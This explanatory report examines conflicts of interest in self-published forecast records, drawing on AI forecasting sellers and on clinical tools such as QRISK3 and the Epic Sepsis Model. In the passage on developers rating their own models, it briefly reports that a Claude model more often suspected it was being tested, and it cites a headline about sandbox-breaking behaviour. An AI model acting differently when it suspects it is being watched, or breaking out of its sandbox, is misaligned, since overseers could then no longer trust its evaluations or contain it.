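# Can a seller's own forecast record be trusted? Conflict-of-interest rules for AI risk forecasts, with lessons from clinical prediction tools

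## Risk forecasts, their verification and the seller's conflict of interest

A risk forecast states the likelihood of a harmful or costly event, such as a loan default, a flood or a heart attack. Several companies now sell access to AI-generated forecasts, and some of them also publish the figures buyers use to judge those forecasts. A forecast is self-published if its producer also publishes it and reports how it turned out. Buyers have difficulty knowing how far to rely on figures that a seller reports about its own forecasts.

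Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, and they may well be right, but a buyer would still want to know how many other accounts the founders had opened and how those had performed.

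The phrase "AI risk forecast" has two meanings, and this report covers both. It can mean an AI system's forecast of any risk, such as a drought. It can also mean a forecast of harm from AI systems, whoever makes it, such as a developer's rating of the chance that its new model will help someone attack a hospital's computers. A developer that rates a model it hopes to sell is in much the same position as a company that scores its own stock forecasts. But the developer's rating is harder to check, because the events are rare, people disagree about what counts as one, and the developer may act on the rating and prevent the harm.

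This matters more now because AI forecasts have become good. According to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equalled or beat top human forecasters on standard questions by late 2026, and start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen were offering them to customers. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who discloses that he works with Preseen, judged language models close to human performance, a year after writing that they could not compete with the best people. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that professional forecasters finished ahead of the best bots in that summer's contest, but by a margin that chance could easily produce. The record is much weaker on questions about AI itself. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for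 example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. Good results on elections are therefore weak evidence that forecasts about what AI systems will do are reliable.

### A clinical prediction tool

Doctors have used published risk forecasts for decades. A clinical prediction tool is a model that estimates a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) introduced QRISK3, which estimates the chance that a person will develop coronary heart disease or have a stroke within ten years. A doctor enters the patient's age, blood pressure, smoking status, cholesterol and several diagnoses, and the tool returns a percentage.

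One of the worked cases is a 44-year-old white man who smokes heavily and has migraines. His risk is 9.2% when calculated with the previous version's variables and 11% with QRISK3, which also includes migraine. English guidance at the time counted 10% or more as high risk, so the change of model could determine whether he takes a drug to lower his risk.

Developing such a model means choosing predictors and fitting a weight to each from the records of past patients. The QRISK3 developers used 7.89 million patients at 981 general practices in England, then tested the finished model on 2.67 million patients at 328 other practices. They needed the other practices because a model nearly always performs better on the data used to build it. With many predictors and too few patients, the fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample that do not recur in other patients.

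### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Three measures describe how such a trial went.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should fall ill; if 35 do, the forecasts are too low. When QRISK3 was tested, the average predicted risk was 4.7% for women and 6.4% for men, and the observed risks were 5.8% and 7.5%. The developers called this good calibration because predicted and observed risks were close in each tenth of patients, from the lowest risk to the highest. A reader could also say that the average forecast for women was nearly a fifth too low. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) points out that how much miscalibration is too much is subjective.

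Discrimination is how well a model ranks the cases that have the outcome above the cases that do not. The usual measure is the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% and 40% to two events that happen, and 50% and 10% to two that do not. Pairing each event that happens with each one that does not gives four pairs. The forecaster ranks three of them correctly and gets one wrong (40% against 50%), so the AUC is 0.75. QRISK3 scored 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men on the C statistic, a close relative of the AUC.

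A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all four probabilities in the example keeps the ranking the same, so the AUC is still 0.75, but the average forecast drops to about 24% when half of the events happen. Forecasts can also be accurate on average but wrong for some groups. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model of death after a heart attack. It predicted the total number of deaths to within about 1%, but overestimated the risk for patients it placed above 20%, the ones for whom a doctor is most likely to act.

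The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The four forecasts above have squared errors of 0.01, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.01, which average about 0.16. A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25. A simple or rival forecast used for comparison like this is called a baseline, and a Brier score means little without one. For example, if an event happens once in a hundred cases, anyone can score 0.01 by forecasting 0% every time.

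### External and independent validation

External validation means testing a prediction model on people or events that its developers did not use to build it. Riley and colleagues stress that testers should apply the model exactly as published, without refitting it to the new data. Collins and colleagues also want the new data to come from a different source. By that standard, the QRISK3 test was only an internal validation, because the developers drew the practices for building and testing the model at random from one database, and all the practices used the same record software.

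Independent validation also requires that the people who run the test have no stake in the model and had no part in building it. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues themselves wrote that an independent study would be a more stringent test and should follow.

A team based mainly in Bern has since independently tested QRISK3 and two rival tools on about 300,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026, *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*). QRISK3's AUC was 0.72 in women and 0.69 in men, far below the developers' figures. The Bern team also found that QRISK3 predicted too much risk, whereas the developers' trial had found that it predicted slightly too little.

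The gap between the two sets of results could have explanations other than an inflated claim by the seller. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, whereas the developers' patients were 25 to 84. Age is a very strong predictor of heart disease, so a tool gets a higher ranking score when it can place 30-year-olds below 80-year-olds, which it cannot do in UK Biobank. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues attribute part of their improvement over an early version to a wider age range. Volunteers for health studies also tend to be healthier than other people, which would make the predicted risks look too high. A different team had already obtained almost the same scores from UK Biobank, which supports the arithmetic but doesn't show how well the tool works for patients outside that group.

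Outsiders do not always find worse results than developers do. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues report that independent studies of the previous version, QRISK2, found performance comparable to the developers' own results. An independent test adds a result that is made public whether the model does well or badly. Collins and colleagues suspect that developers are less likely to publish a validation in which their model does badly.

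### Prospective verification and backtests

Every test so far used patients whose outcomes were already recorded. The QRISK3 paper has "prospective cohort study" in its title because the records follow patients forward in time, but the last outcomes date from 2015 and the paper from 2017. Forecasters would call this a backtest, a test run after the outcomes are known. Prospective verification compares outcomes with forecasts that the forecaster fixed before anyone knew those outcomes.

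The difference is modest for a tool like QRISK3, whose formula uses a short list of facts from before the illness, but it can be very large for a language model. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, identify two ways the answer leaks into a backtest. The model may have read about the event in its training data, or it may find a later report when it searches the web. Search engines' date filters do not prevent the second kind of leak. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, a 2026 audit, tested Google's filter on 393 questions with known answers and found that for 41% of them, at least one page revealed the answer.

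The choice of questions can also leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which appeared in a set of questions that had resolved (their outcomes had been decided) by January 2024. The question could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. A forecaster who knows the test is a backtest can infer the answer without knowing anything about Sudan.

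Prospective verification avoids these leaks, but it requires waiting for the outcomes. *Predictors and Orchestrators* (Lekhak, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts spring flow and the water level in a well in the Edwards Aquifer in Texas, which supplies more than two million people. Users must pump less when flow or level drops below set thresholds, so the forecasts warn of a costly event and are AI risk forecasts in the first sense. In August 2026 the system made 96 forecasts, in four weekly runs that each covered two sites and 1 to 12 weeks ahead, so the longest-range forecasts could not be checked for 12 weeks. The software stored every forecast when it was issued and later added the measured value beside it. A forecast ledger is a complete, dated list of this kind that includes the failures and the still-open forecasts.

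When Lekhak and colleagues wrote up their results, they could check only 12 of the 96 forecasts, because the target dates of the other 84 had not yet passed. The average error in those 12 was small, 4.3% for spring flow and 0.19% for the well, but none looked more than three weeks ahead, so the harder, longer-range forecasts remained untested. One of the small errors also mattered because it put the flow on the wrong side of a drought threshold. On 3 August the system forecast a minimum flow of 5.86 cubic metres per second for the week, just above the threshold of 5.66 for the second drought stage, but the measured minimum was 5.55. Lekhak and colleagues write at one point that the early figures confirm the accuracy of their backtest, but they are right when they say later that the sample is too small to establish live skill.

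Some records fall between the two kinds of test. *When Is Fresh AI Stock Analysis Worth It?* (2026) examines stock forecasts from iPulse AI, an investment research platform. The evidence is prospective in that the platform generated and dated each forecast before the market moved, which protects the forecasts from hindsight. The scoring lacks that protection because the researchers designed the analysis afterwards, without a preregistered plan, and could choose what to count when the results already existed.

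### Conflict of interest

In a self-published record, the seller makes those choices, which creates a conflict of interest. Medicine has a settled definition of the term. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. In medicine, the primary interests are the welfare of patients, the integrity of research and the quality of teaching. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and some are desirable. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition, not because it corrupts more.

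For a company that sells forecasts, the primary interest is forecasting accurately and reporting truthfully how the forecasts turned out, and the secondary interest is revenue. For an AI developer that rates its own model, the primary interest is a sound estimate of the harm the model could cause, and the secondary interest is releasing and selling it.

A conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest has changed anything. The National Academies call the finding of a conflict a "judgment about the situation and not about the professional", so saying that a seller has one does not accuse anyone of misconduct. Conflict-of-interest policies are based on circumstances that anyone can check, because outsiders can seldom establish motives and a person may lean towards the profitable answer without noticing.

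People with a conflict of interest often argue that they should be judged by their results, not their finances. The National Academies answer that most people affected by a medical decision cannot judge it, and that experts may be able to only after the harm is done. The argument is stronger for forecasters than for doctors, because a forecast eventually proves right or wrong in public. But it holds only if the results are complete and the scoring is fair, and in a self-published record both depend on the forecaster.

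*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026), a study of iPulse AI's forecasts by an author at the company, shows how much the choice of scoring method can change measured accuracy. The platform asks seven AI "advisors" whether an asset will rise or fall. In the cases where they agreed least, the average of their forecasts pointed the right way 44% of the time, while the direction that most of them chose was right 54% of the time. Both figures come from the same forecasts and outcomes, so a seller could publish only the higher one without saying anything false.

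Ramdowar published both. The study also reports that the advisors' average forecast missed the actual return by 15.15 percentage points, compared with 14.99 for a baseline that assumed no price would change. The conflict of interest was present throughout, yet Ramdowar published a result unfavourable to the product.

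## Establishing what the publisher stands to gain

Ramdowar, who published that unfavourable result, founded the company behind iPulse AI and discloses this in the paper, so the conflict of interest is quick to find. Working out how it could affect the figures takes longer, because a founder can gain from a good record in several ways, and each creates an incentive to skew a different part of the record.

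A reader can begin by listing who made the forecasts, who scored them and who published the scores. In a self-published record, all three may be the same. The reader can then check each name for the stakes in the table below and ask which choices in the record each stake could have influenced. If the publisher gives enough detail, the reader can work out what the result would have been under a different choice. The list should also include anything still unknown, since a company that does not mention investors may still have them.

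| Stake | Where to look | How it could bend the record |
|---|---|---|
| Equity (shares in the company) | Disclosure statements, share-offering documents | A good record raises the value of the shares, so owners may publish their best result shortly before a sale |
| Subscriptions or credits (units that customers buy in advance and spend on forecasts) | Price lists, software directories | The seller may display forecasts that attract customers and remove those that failed |
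| Trading positions | Public exchange accounts, disclosure statements | A published forecast can move the price in favour of a bet that the seller has already placed |
| Fundraising | News of investment rounds | A seller that needs money soon may report early, while a lucky run lasts |
| Ownership of the benchmark (the test that ranks rival systems) | The test's authors and funders | The owner can choose questions and scoring rules that suit its own system |
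| Career | Authors' jobs and earlier claims | Someone who has promised that a method works may keep analysing the data until it appears to |

A firm that sells subscriptions wants to show its best forecasts, but one that trades on its forecasts has reason to keep the best ones private until it has made its trades.

### iPulse AI and its founder

In the October 2026 paper, Ramdowar discloses "a commercial interest in the platform studied". The November paper, *When Is Fresh AI Stock Analysis Worth It?*, names Ramdowar as founder of Future Edge Group FZE, which runs the platform, but does not explain how the firm earns money. It sells subscriptions. Capterra's software directory entry, *iPulse AI Software Review 2026* (2026), lists a free plan that covers 10 assets and a $19-a-month plan that covers all of them. The founder's own entry in another directory, *iPulse AI* (russlan, 2026), gives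 the same price and shows recurring revenue of $10,000 a month. At $19 each, that would be a little over 500 subscribers, so a few hundred more would make a large difference to the business.

Ramdowar writes in *We Ran 4,523 AI Forecasts. 77% Contained Opposing Views* that iPulse AI "does not receive a benefit when somebody trades more frequently", because it is not a broker. That rules out commission on trades. The article does not mention subscription income, though it ends by inviting readers to try the product. The two papers' disclosures also do not make clear whether Ramdowar or the firm owns any of the shares that the platform rates, or whether the firm is looking for investors.

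Subscriptions also affect who can see the record. Capterra lists access to all past forecasts as a feature of the paid plan, so a customer may need to pay, or use the seven-day free trial, to see the full history. On its profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, iPulse AI promises only selected datasets. Ramdowar released the individual forecasts behind the October paper but kept the matching outcomes private, so outsiders have to get share prices elsewhere to measure the platform's errors.

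The October paper covers 928 forecasts that the platform issued in four batches between April and July 2026. They predicted price changes about three months ahead for 232 assets, most of them shares. With all four batches combined, the platform did slightly worse than predicting no change. This could be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.23 percentage points in the platform's favour to 0.56 against it. The platform predicted the direction correctly 48% of the time, while always predicting "up" would have been correct 51% of the time.

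The batches differed greatly, which the overall result does not show. In the first, the platform's error was 18.88 points, against 16.97 for no change. In each of the other three, it did slightly better than no change. A seller could have dropped the first batch, said that the software had improved since, and reported that the platform beat no change on the remaining 696 forecasts, with an average error of about 13.9 points against 14.3. Ramdowar kept the first batch in, but had not preregistered this analysis either, so nothing would have prevented the omission.

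The November paper converts forecasts into investment returns. For each of three periods of about three months, Ramdowar used several methods to pick ten of 203 stocks and compared the returns with those of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One method compared the platform's old price targets with current share prices and, as a safeguard, marked down stocks whose price had moved sharply. Another used newly generated reports and deducted $3,000 from the portfolio for them.

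The old targets beat the fund in all three periods, by 1.08, 0.12 and 0.09 percentage points. That record would look good in an advertisement, but when Ramdowar extended the first period to nearly six months, the old-target portfolio lost 11.26% while the fund gained 3.46%. The 0.12-point lead also disappears without dividends that the companies had announced but not confirmed as paid.

The new reports did better, but their returns depended on a few big winners. Their best three-month return was 22.45%, against 4.47% for the fund, but would have been 2.22% without Moderna, the vaccine maker. In the other two short periods, the new reports averaged 4.24% and the fund 1.66%. Removing the best stock from each of the reports' portfolios cuts their average to 1.15%. Any portfolio of ten stocks would do worse without its best one, so this doesn't prove that the picks were lucky. But when returns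 depend this much on single stocks, three overlapping periods are far too few to tell luck from skill.

Ramdowar reports all these weaknesses, and the abstract mentions both the six-month loss and the dependence on Moderna. The stake is easier to see in the paper's main question, which is when a new AI analysis is worth its cost compared with an old one. That question assumes the analysis has some value. Someone with no product to sell might have started by comparing the analysis with a prediction of no change. In that comparison, which the paper covers only briefly, the new reports had an average error of 13.51 points and predicting no change had 13.75.

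### FutureSearch's trading record

FutureSearch, led by its co-founder Dan Schwarz, has a longer list of known stakes. It charges for forecasts, it bets real money on them, and it runs its own accuracy tests of forecasting systems. It also publishes trading results as part of its track record. FutureSearch (2026) reported these figures as of 10 and 11 August 2026:

| Portfolio | Started | Return | Settled bets |
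|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, simulated | February 2026 | +49.8% | 44 won, 39 lost |
| Kalshi, real money | June 2026 | +5.9% | none |
| Polymarket (another betting exchange), simulated | April 2026 | −19.6% | 24 won, 21 lost |
| S&P 500 shares, simulated | August 2025 | +27.5% before costs | not applicable |

FutureSearch includes the third row, which a seller who wanted only to impress could have left out. It also lists 214 individual positions, most of them with the price it paid, the market's probability and its own. Some were embarrassing losses. For example, FutureSearch gave an 88% chance of a ceasefire agreement between Russia and Ukraine by the end of June when the market's probability was 8%, and there was no agreement.

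The list also shows where the profit came from, which the headline figures do not. The largest win, $26,609, was a simulated bet that Chong Won-oh would not become mayor of Seoul. FutureSearch gave Chong an 87% chance, while the market price implied 90%. The bet against Chong therefore looked slightly underpriced at 10 cents for a possible dollar, and it paid off when Chong lost. The second-largest win, $8,726, also came from an outcome FutureSearch thought unlikely, with a forecast of 8%.

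Each simulated betting portfolio started with $100,000, and by August the two together were up about $30,200. The two long shots brought in $35,300, so without them the portfolios would have lost about $5,100. Removing the best bets afterwards is a harsh test of a strategy that buys long shots, since it should produce many small losses and an occasional large win. Both bets may have been good at the price. But so far most of the money has come from two events that FutureSearch itself did not expect, so the 49.8% gain may not mean that it is often right when the market is wrong.

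The real-money account is harder to fake because its trades are public on Kalshi, but it is also harder to interpret. None of the trades had settled by 11 August, so the 5.9% gain depended on the latest market prices. FutureSearch reports an annualised return of 39.7%, which it warns is an early extrapolation. Open bets accounted for only $3,745 of the account's $5,910 gain. FutureSearch does not explain the remaining $2,165, which could come from positions it sold early or from interest.

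Real bets also give the publisher a new stake. *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) describes how FutureSearch's simulated Kalshi portfolio began. The company counted only the shares on offer at acceptable prices, and could fill an average of about 43% of each intended position. In markets that thin, a few customers who follow a published forecast could move the price. If FutureSearch had already bought, the value of its open bets would rise, and so would its reported return, before anyone knew whether the forecast was right. There is no evidence that this has happened. Readers can guard against it by giving more weight to settled bets than to open ones.

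The trading record covers only part of what the company forecasts. In February FutureSearch made forecasts for 153 Kalshi markets and took positions in the 24 where it disagreed enough with the market price and expected a sufficient return. It says it had already screened out sports, cryptocurrency and questions on which insiders might know the answer. These rules are sensible for a trader, and the company states them openly, but a customer who wants a forecast on an excluded subject learns nothing from the results.

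The share portfolio rests on company valuations from 5 August 2025, which FutureSearch sold that summer under the name Stockfisher. It bets on 51 companies and against 231 others. The S&P 500 rose 23.5% over the same period. The simulation leaves out trading commissions, dividends and the fees for borrowing shares to bet against, and those borrowing fees could matter with 231 such bets. FutureSearch dates the valuations, but its results page gives no date for the rule that turned them into a portfolio. If the company chose the rule later, it could have picked one it knew had worked.

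FutureSearch's second public record, *Published forecasts*, is less useful for judging accuracy. It notes the outcomes of two of the forecasts it includes. FutureSearch gave a 93% chance that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would trade publicly before OpenAI, which happened. It also gave 24 November as its median date for the pricing of Anthropic's share offering, which came on 18 November. Both were good forecasts, but users and the company decide which forecasts to publish and can remove one with a single click, so the collection is not a complete record.

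### AI developers that rate their own models

Developers publish forecasts about their products too, usually called risk assessments. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This rating is an AI risk forecast in the second sense, because it forecasts harm from an AI system.

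Most of the stakes in the table apply to Anthropic. It earns revenue from its models, and a high rating could delay a release or restrict who may buy. It issued the rating in the same month as its share offering, when investors were deciding what the company was worth. The people who carry out such assessments may own shares and depend on the company for their careers. Some incentives favor a high rating. A developer known for caution would suffer if a model it had called safe caused serious harm, and a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its capabilities.

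The form of the rating matters as much as the motive. FutureSearch gave a probability of 87% for the Seoul election, so anyone can count that forecast against it. Anthropic rated its model's risk "low" without giving a number. If the model causes serious damage next year, Anthropic can reply that unlikely events sometimes happen, and if it causes none, the rating will seem correct even if the risk was considerable.

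According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also disclosed that the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A company that only wanted to reassure buyers would have left that out, so the disclosure counts in favour of Anthropic's candour, but it is also a reason to be less confident in the rating.

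### Can a forecasting system have a stake?

FutureSearch describes its AI research as "100% transparent and totally neutral" and contrasts it with research by human analysts, who may leave things out. An AI system has no financial stake in the ordinary sense, because it owns no shares and loses no income when a customer cancels. But its owner does have a stake, and the owner chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides which forecasts to publish, so a forecast can still serve the owner's interest.

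The owner's interest can also get into the forecasts less obviously, through the choice of which version of the system to keep. Suppose a company tries out two versions and keeps the one whose users renew more often. If customers like confident forecasts, the company will end up with an overconfident system after a few rounds, even if nobody set out to build one. A statement that the founder owns the company would not reveal this, so a buyer should treat it separately from the owner's shareholding and ask how the seller decides which version to keep. Ramdowar's list of changes between batches includes a newer Gemini model from Google and additional company accounts, which are ordinary technical improvements and no evidence of tuning for customer retention.

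Even so, customers sometimes want things that do not make forecasts more accurate. In August 2026, one Capterra reviewer complained that new in-depth analyses came only every few weeks and asked for one every week. Weekly reports might well sell more subscriptions, but Ramdowar's November study suggests that they would do little to improve accuracy. Over about three months, the average error of new reports was only 0.04 points smaller than that of old reports updated with a simple calculation, which applied their predicted growth to the current share price.

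A system might also favour the company that built its underlying model. In February 2026, FutureSearch's Kalshi forecasts were the median of three estimates, two from Anthropic's Claude Opus and one from Gemini. Some of the questions were about Anthropic's competitors. On whether xAI, a rival of both Anthropic and Google, would have a top-ranked model in 2026, the two Claude estimates were 78% and 82%, both higher than Gemini's 62%. One question is too few to show whether a model favours its maker, but the same comparison over a few hundred questions could show it.

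### Why a seller may still be accurate

Revenue gives a seller a reason to flatter its record, but also a reason to forecast well. Customers can leave a service that keeps misleading them, and a company that bets on its own forecasts loses money when they are wrong. In February, before it had any results, FutureSearch wrote that if its simulated Kalshi portfolio lost money, the forecaster would not be adding value. By that standard, the Polymarket losses count against the forecaster, and FutureSearch published them. Its real-money account is a stronger commitment because Kalshi also holds the trading history, so FutureSearch cannot quietly delete a bad bet.

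This argument gives good reason to expect sellers to try to forecast accurately, but less reason to trust how they report the results, because choosing a flattering figure is much easier than improving the system. Real bets help only if the possible loss is large compared with the business a good record brings in. FutureSearch's results do not show how large its forecasting business is, so a reader cannot tell whether a loss on a $100,000 account would be serious or just a marketing expense.

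Customers can punish bad forecasts only if they notice them. All 11 reviewers on Capterra gave iPulse AI five stars, although Ramdowar's own October study found no clear gain in accuracy over predicting that prices would stay the same. Several reviewers praised the clear rankings and the time saved, which may be good reasons to be pleased. One had put all their available cash into the platform's top five picks a few months earlier and was happy with the results. Five stocks over a few months are too little evidence to judge the forecasts, but a customer who is making money has little reason to check them.

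## Judging a seller's own validation: the record of clinical prediction tools

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis before anyone independent of its seller had published a test of it. They did so even though hospitals ought to be harder to mislead than small investors, because they employ statisticians and record what happens to every patient. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors often miss them.

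### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals. Its clinical prediction tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, uses the data in those records to recalculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in internal documents and in results it had reported jointly with some customers.

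In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63.

At Michigan's alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. An early warning is most useful for patients doctors have not yet treated, but the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

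Epic replied that Michigan had not tuned the tool before judging it. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a spokesperson called Michigan's threshold relatively low, suitable for a team that "wants to cast a wide net", and said a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of them at Michigan's threshold. The reply also doesn't affect the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC measures ranking across all possible thresholds.

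Epic also argued that the model had helped patients. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, that in studies published by customers the model cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and got patients antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. A mediocre forecast could do some good if it makes nurses check patients more often. But hospitals that install a sepsis alarm usually try to improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so a later fall in deaths is weak evidence that the alarm helped unless there is a comparison group. Few studies in this field have one. A rapid review by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, found eight primary studies of sepsis prediction tools that qualified for full review, and 36 before-and-after studies with no separate comparison group.

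### Why the two figures differed

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He said the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. Billing habits vary between hospitals and departments, so the codes don't reliably show who was ill. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted on it, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies, and left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened. Hospitals buy the model for early warning of sepsis that doctors haven't recognised, but according to Singh, Epic trained it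 to predict the sepsis that doctors do recognise, at the time they recognise it.

A later Michigan study measured how much the timing matters. The researchers took the scores the model had given 77,000 adults in the hospital's normal operations, and calculated the AUC with and without the later ones. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives three results:

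| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores from the whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Every row covers the same model at the same hospital. With late scores included, the Michigan researchers got a better figure than Epic had ever advertised. Without them, the model was little better than chance, probably because some of its inputs, such as antibiotics, are themselves signs that a doctor suspects sepsis. Similarly, a system that looks up the betting odds before forecasting an election will score well but add nothing for someone who can already see those odds.

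Hospitals also differ in their patients, and researchers from Michigan and two other universities found that the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Michigan Medicine is a large referral centre that treats many such patients. Across all the outside tests of the first version, the AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

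Epic had chosen a convenient and flattering definition that did not match what hospitals wanted the tool to do, though the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 does not show that it cheated. The result for hospitals was the same whatever the motive. A company with nothing to sell might have made the same choice, since billing codes are easy to collect, but it would have had less reason to keep that definition once the results looked good.

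### Payments to hospitals that adopt the tool

Epic does not charge for the sepsis model, and for some years it has paid hospitals that adopt its features. A 2021 investigation by the medical news site STAT found that health systems could receive up to $1 million for using Epic's algorithms and making other upgrades, under an "honor roll" that began in 2017. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* includes Epic's reply that the programme is voluntary and required a sepsis prediction model, which could be Epic's, a competitor's or one the hospital had built itself.

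That is a fair point, but a hospital that already runs Epic's software would find Epic's free model by far the easiest way to qualify. Glenn Cohen, a health-law professor at Harvard, objected that Epic was citing its adoption rates as a sign of quality while paying for adoption. Buyers of any forecast should be wary of customer numbers for this reason.

Epic is still making these payments. In August 2026 it named 87 health systems across its honor roll and related awards. Among them, FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000 and Temple Health in Philadelphia received $418,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026). The published criteria cover broad areas such as infrastructure and patient experience, so it is unclear whether a sepsis model still counts towards the money.

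### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. The model is in use at 731 hospitals, but outside researchers learned these figures from two Epic employees in a Microsoft Teams meeting.

Three outside tests appeared in the first half of 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed patients at four health systems from the day each one switched to the new version. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model at Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing clinicians its scores. Tuttle and colleagues also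 kept the scores hidden from clinicians, at three Boston-area hospitals, but tested the standard version without local adjustment.

| Test of version 2 | Visits and stays | Scoring | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | Three sites | Not published | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | Once per visit | 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at the four systems |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Once per visit, under three definitions of sepsis | 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 |
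| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | Once per stay | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | The same 31,951 | Every hour | 0.62 |

This time the outsiders largely confirmed the seller's figures. The new version also beat the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84, at all four health systems that compared them. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Criticism of the first version evidently helped Epic, since the second corrects several faults that outsiders had found.

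The table also shows how much a seller's choice of definition can change the measured performance of a model. Dutta and colleagues applied one model to one set of visits and changed only the definition of sepsis. The definition behind Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. Sepsis-3, the usual research definition and the one on which the model was trained, gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. All three definitions are respectable, so buyers need to know whether the seller chose one before seeing the results.

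The last two rows differ even more, although the patients and the definition of sepsis are the same. Scoring once per stay compares the highest scores of patients who developed sepsis with the highest scores of those who didn't. Tuttle and colleagues point out that this uses hindsight. For a patient with sepsis, the tester looks only at the eight hours before it began, and nobody on the ward knows at the time which eight hours those are. A false alarm two days earlier isn't counted. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them. Scoring every hour tests the prediction a nurse would want, which is whether this patient will develop sepsis in the next eight hours. Scored that way, the model gave about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when scored by stay.

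The AUC of 0.62 may understate how well the model generally performs. Wong, Currey and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with time limits of 4 to 12 hours, and got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86. Their hospitals had adjusted the model to local patients, and the studies pooled predictions from all hours, while the Tufts team averaged hour-by-hour results. But all these figures are lower than the matching per-visit figures, which sellers usually quote.

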